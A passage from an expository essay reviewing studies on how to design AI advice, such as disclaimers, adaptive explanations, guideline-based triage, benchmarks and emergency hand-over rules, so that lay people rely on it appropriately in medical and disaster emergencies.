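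All of these participants could do a fair part of the task alone. In the face-matching experiment, their unaided answers were right about 88% of the time. The man with the headache may have no first answer, or only a hopeful one that the AI may agree with to please him. Ruling out an alternative suits him better, because he can ask what in the AI's answer rules out a bleed without having a diagnosis of his own. Buçinca and colleagues mention this routine but did not test it.

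### Changing the message

Designers can also change what the user reads without changing the procedure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such changes with ordinary advice from GPT-4o. The 400 American participants answered two logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing the advice.

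One group saw, under every answer, a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a second group, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had given a low probability. A third group saw an argument or calculation that stopped short of the answer, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending.

On the logic questions, all three changes helped people resist wrong advice. People who saw highlighting or had to work out the answer also seemed to follow right advice less often, but that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. For the jars, none of the changes improved that balance. Withholding the answer there made people keep their own estimates more often, including some they should have changed. People also took significantly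 longer when the answer was withheld.

The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under right and wrong answers, so it could only have helped by prompting people to use what they already knew. The benefit is also one favourable result among several comparisons, and it conflicts with Peters and Scharlau's finding that telling people to be sceptical had no effect. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy on the logic questions. Participants got 36% right alone and 46% with advice, but would have got about 50% by copying every AI answer. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

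Highlighting has a different weakness, in that it marks uncertainty about words, which a user who doesn't know this can easily take for uncertainty about facts. A model may give similar probabilities to "severe" and "intense", which mean much the same to a patient, and a very high probability to the words of a false medical claim. The colours would then draw the reader's attention to the choice between synonyms instead of the false claim.

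### Adapting to how much the user trusts the AI

Disclaimers give the same warning to users who trust an AI too much and those who trust it too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a simulated AI that gave reasons for its advice when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. The participants were lay people answering school science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each participant answered 30 problems, deciding alone before seeing the AI's answer and confidence level. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

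Doctors' trust strongly affected whether they accepted a diagnosis. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive version, users whose trust was below 5 saw a short explanation supporting the advice, which reduced underreliance by 13–31%, depending on the task. Users whose trust was above 8 saw one or two reasons why the advice might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Neither type of explanation increased the opposite mistake by as much, and decisions became more accurate. Showing the same explanations all the time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

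The researchers also tested delays that added no new information. When trust was high, making lay people wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice didn't help. Waiting may also account for part of the supporting explanations' effect, because people who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

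These are among the best results for any remedy, but they depend on conditions that rarely hold outside the laboratory. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem, so their trust rose and fell with the AI's recent performance, and the explanations could correct for those swings. Someone with a sudden headache may be using the chatbot for the first time, with no past performance to judge it by. Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict trust well enough from people's behaviour, so the system had to ask participants to rate their trust each time. A developer could also abuse this design by showing doubtful users arguments for the AI's advice while leaving out the reasons for doubt.

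### Systems that follow a nurse's questions

Designers can try to make advice more reliable and easier to act on, instead of asking people to judge it better. *ALLMTS*, which a Polish software company described in October 2026, takes this approach by having a language model follow the guidelines that telephone nurses use.

1. The system reads a note of the patient's symptoms and history, and picks one of 314 guidelines.
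2. The model answers each yes-or-no question in that guideline from the note.
3. A fixed rule recommends the level of care attached to the most urgent question with the answer "yes".

The developers tested it on 566 invented cases. It chose the right level of care in 95% of them, compared with 47% for the same model without the guidelines. Overtriage fell from 44% to 2% of cases and undertriage from 10% to 4%. A model that simply read the chosen guideline and picked a level of care was right 90% of the time, so most of the improvement came from access to the right guideline.

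Those cases suited the system unusually well because the team behind the guidelines had written each one to test a particular guideline question. On two sets of cases from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that the cases in these sets lacked details needed to apply the guidelines, so someone would have had to ask the patient for them.

The system tested can't ask for missing facts, and it treats anything left out of the note as absent. If the man writes "terrible headache" but doesn't say that it started suddenly, the system will answer "no" to a question about sudden onset and may recommend less urgent care. The developers are working on a version that can ask for missing facts but haven't yet evaluated it.

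In this design, each recommendation depends on a particular question and answer, which lay people could still find easier to check than an explanation. A patient who saw a wrong answer, such as "Sudden onset: no", could correct it without medical knowledge. The developers tested the system on written notes, so their tests don't show whether patients would notice such mistakes.

### One clear next step

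A correct answer can still leave a user unsure what to do. When Hua and colleagues typed that they felt dizzy, ChatGPT-5.5 responded with advice to lie down, more than a dozen signs that should make them call 911, a list of common causes, and only then the necessary follow-up questions. In their tests, they allowed models up to about 225 words per answer, which takes a healthy adult nearly a minute to read.

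Their benchmark, CARE-Bench (August 2026), therefore scores the immediate step an answer recommends to the patient. They tested 11 models at 269 points in reconstructed medical conversations, first with only the patient's words and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. The table shows how often the models recommended the right step on average.

| Right next step | No instruction | Short instruction |
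|---|---|---|
| Answer a question first | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Look after yourself or watch the symptoms | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| See a professional, not urgently | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Get urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The instruction helped most with non-urgent care. Even with it, models failed to ask the necessary question two-thirds of the time, usually telling the patient to see a professional, but not urgently, so a short, clear answer can still be wrong. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 became more accurate overall but missed 12 of the 51 urgent cases, compared with 8 without it.

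Hua and colleagues tested language models, not people, and another language model classified the answers, so their results can't show whether people act better on a single instruction. A single instruction should at least take less time to read. It may also increase reliance on wrong answers, because it removes the warnings and alternatives that might have made a reader hesitate.

### Handing over to emergency services

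A stricter design replaces the model's judgment with a fixed rule in some cases. For example, a developer could program a chatbot to give the emergency number whenever a user reports certain danger signs. Such a rule would have prevented the failure that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in ChatGPT Health, whose crisis banner disappeared when a suicidal user added that his blood tests were normal.

Rules that send everyone to hospital cause more false alarms. Suppose again that one sudden headache in twenty is a bleed, and compare such a rule with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time about both bleeds and harmless headaches. Among 1,000 people with sudden headaches, the chatbot would miss 2.5 bleeds on average and send about 48 people to hospital needlessly. The rule would miss none and send 950 needlessly. If 65% of people with untreated bleeds die within a year and 18% of those treated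 do, the rule prevents roughly one more death than the chatbot for every 770 extra trips.

Those odds might be acceptable to a patient but not to a crowded hospital. But the comparison assumes that the chatbot is right 95% of the time when real patients describe their own headaches, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study were far less accurate. A rule is safer until someone shows that a chatbot can be that accurate with real patients.

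Rules also depend on what the user types, so the chatbot would have to ask how quickly a headache began, a question that takes a few seconds to answer.

### Seconds or minutes

A delay that is trivial in one emergency can be deadly in another. Participants in the simulated evacuation took an average of 30 to 37 seconds to get out, so the 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues used would roughly double the time, and a 10-second pause would add about a third. The man with the headache has time to answer a question, read a disclaimer and ask what rules out a bleed, because 30 seconds is about a thousandth of the six hours in which a CT scan is most accurate. People with hours before a tsunami can also check an official website.

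In a fire, only a short instruction or a rule people already know is likely to be quick enough. Having the AI withhold its answer is a poor idea in any emergency, because someone who can't work out the recommendation may never receive the warning.

Designers could also slow down only the advice that needs more checking. For the woman in the beach hotel, wrongly staying was a hundred times as bad as leaving unnecessarily. A chatbot could tell her to leave at once, but ask another question or require a pause before telling her it was safe to stay. If the pause made her more sceptical, she would mostly lose reassurance she didn't need. The experiments on delays did not distinguish alarms from reassurances, so the case for this design is an inference from the relative harm of the two mistakes. The design would be wrong where leaving is itself dangerous, as in a tornado.

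### Deciding before the emergency

People can make some of these judgments before an emergency, while they are calm. For example, a family on the coast could agree to walk uphill at any tsunami warning and return only when the official warning centre gives the all-clear. They would then have already decided not to return on a chatbot's reassurance alone. Drills can also give people feedback that real emergencies seldom provide, because the organiser knows which exit was safe and can tell everyone afterwards.

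Experiments on AI advice provide only indirect evidence about such preparation, and their results are mixed. Cabrera and colleagues found that people caught more errors when they knew in advance where a system tended to fail. But in a study by He and colleagues, participants practised on examples where half the advice was wrong, and later relied on the AI less without choosing better. A drill in which the chatbot always fails could teach people to ignore it even when it is right. In medicine, routines applied during diagnosis improve accuracy more than training beforehand, according to research that Buçinca and colleagues cite.

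People may also fail to use what they know. In Robinette and colleagues' study, participants had just walked in through a door with exit signs, yet most followed the robot elsewhere when the smoke appeared. A household plan may therefore need to state plainly that it overrides any adviser, and people may need to rehearse it.

Public bodies could test advisers in advance and approve them for particular kinds of question. No household could do this for itself. To be 95% sure that a chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a public body would have to test it on 299 different emergencies and find no misses. A chatbot that misses exactly 1% would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). The body would have to repeat the test for each new version and include lay people typing their own messages.

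Such approval could change what a lay person can safely do. The woman in the hotel could not safely stay because an adviser that was right 95% of the time told her to. If it were right 99% of the time, its reassurance would lower her risk to about 0.25%, and she could stay without checking anything else. Hospitals could supply 299 bleeds for testing from their records, but few coasts have had nearly that many tsunami warnings. Testers would have to invent most of the tsunami cases, and passing them would be weak evidence that a chatbot could keep up with a real warning as the news changed.
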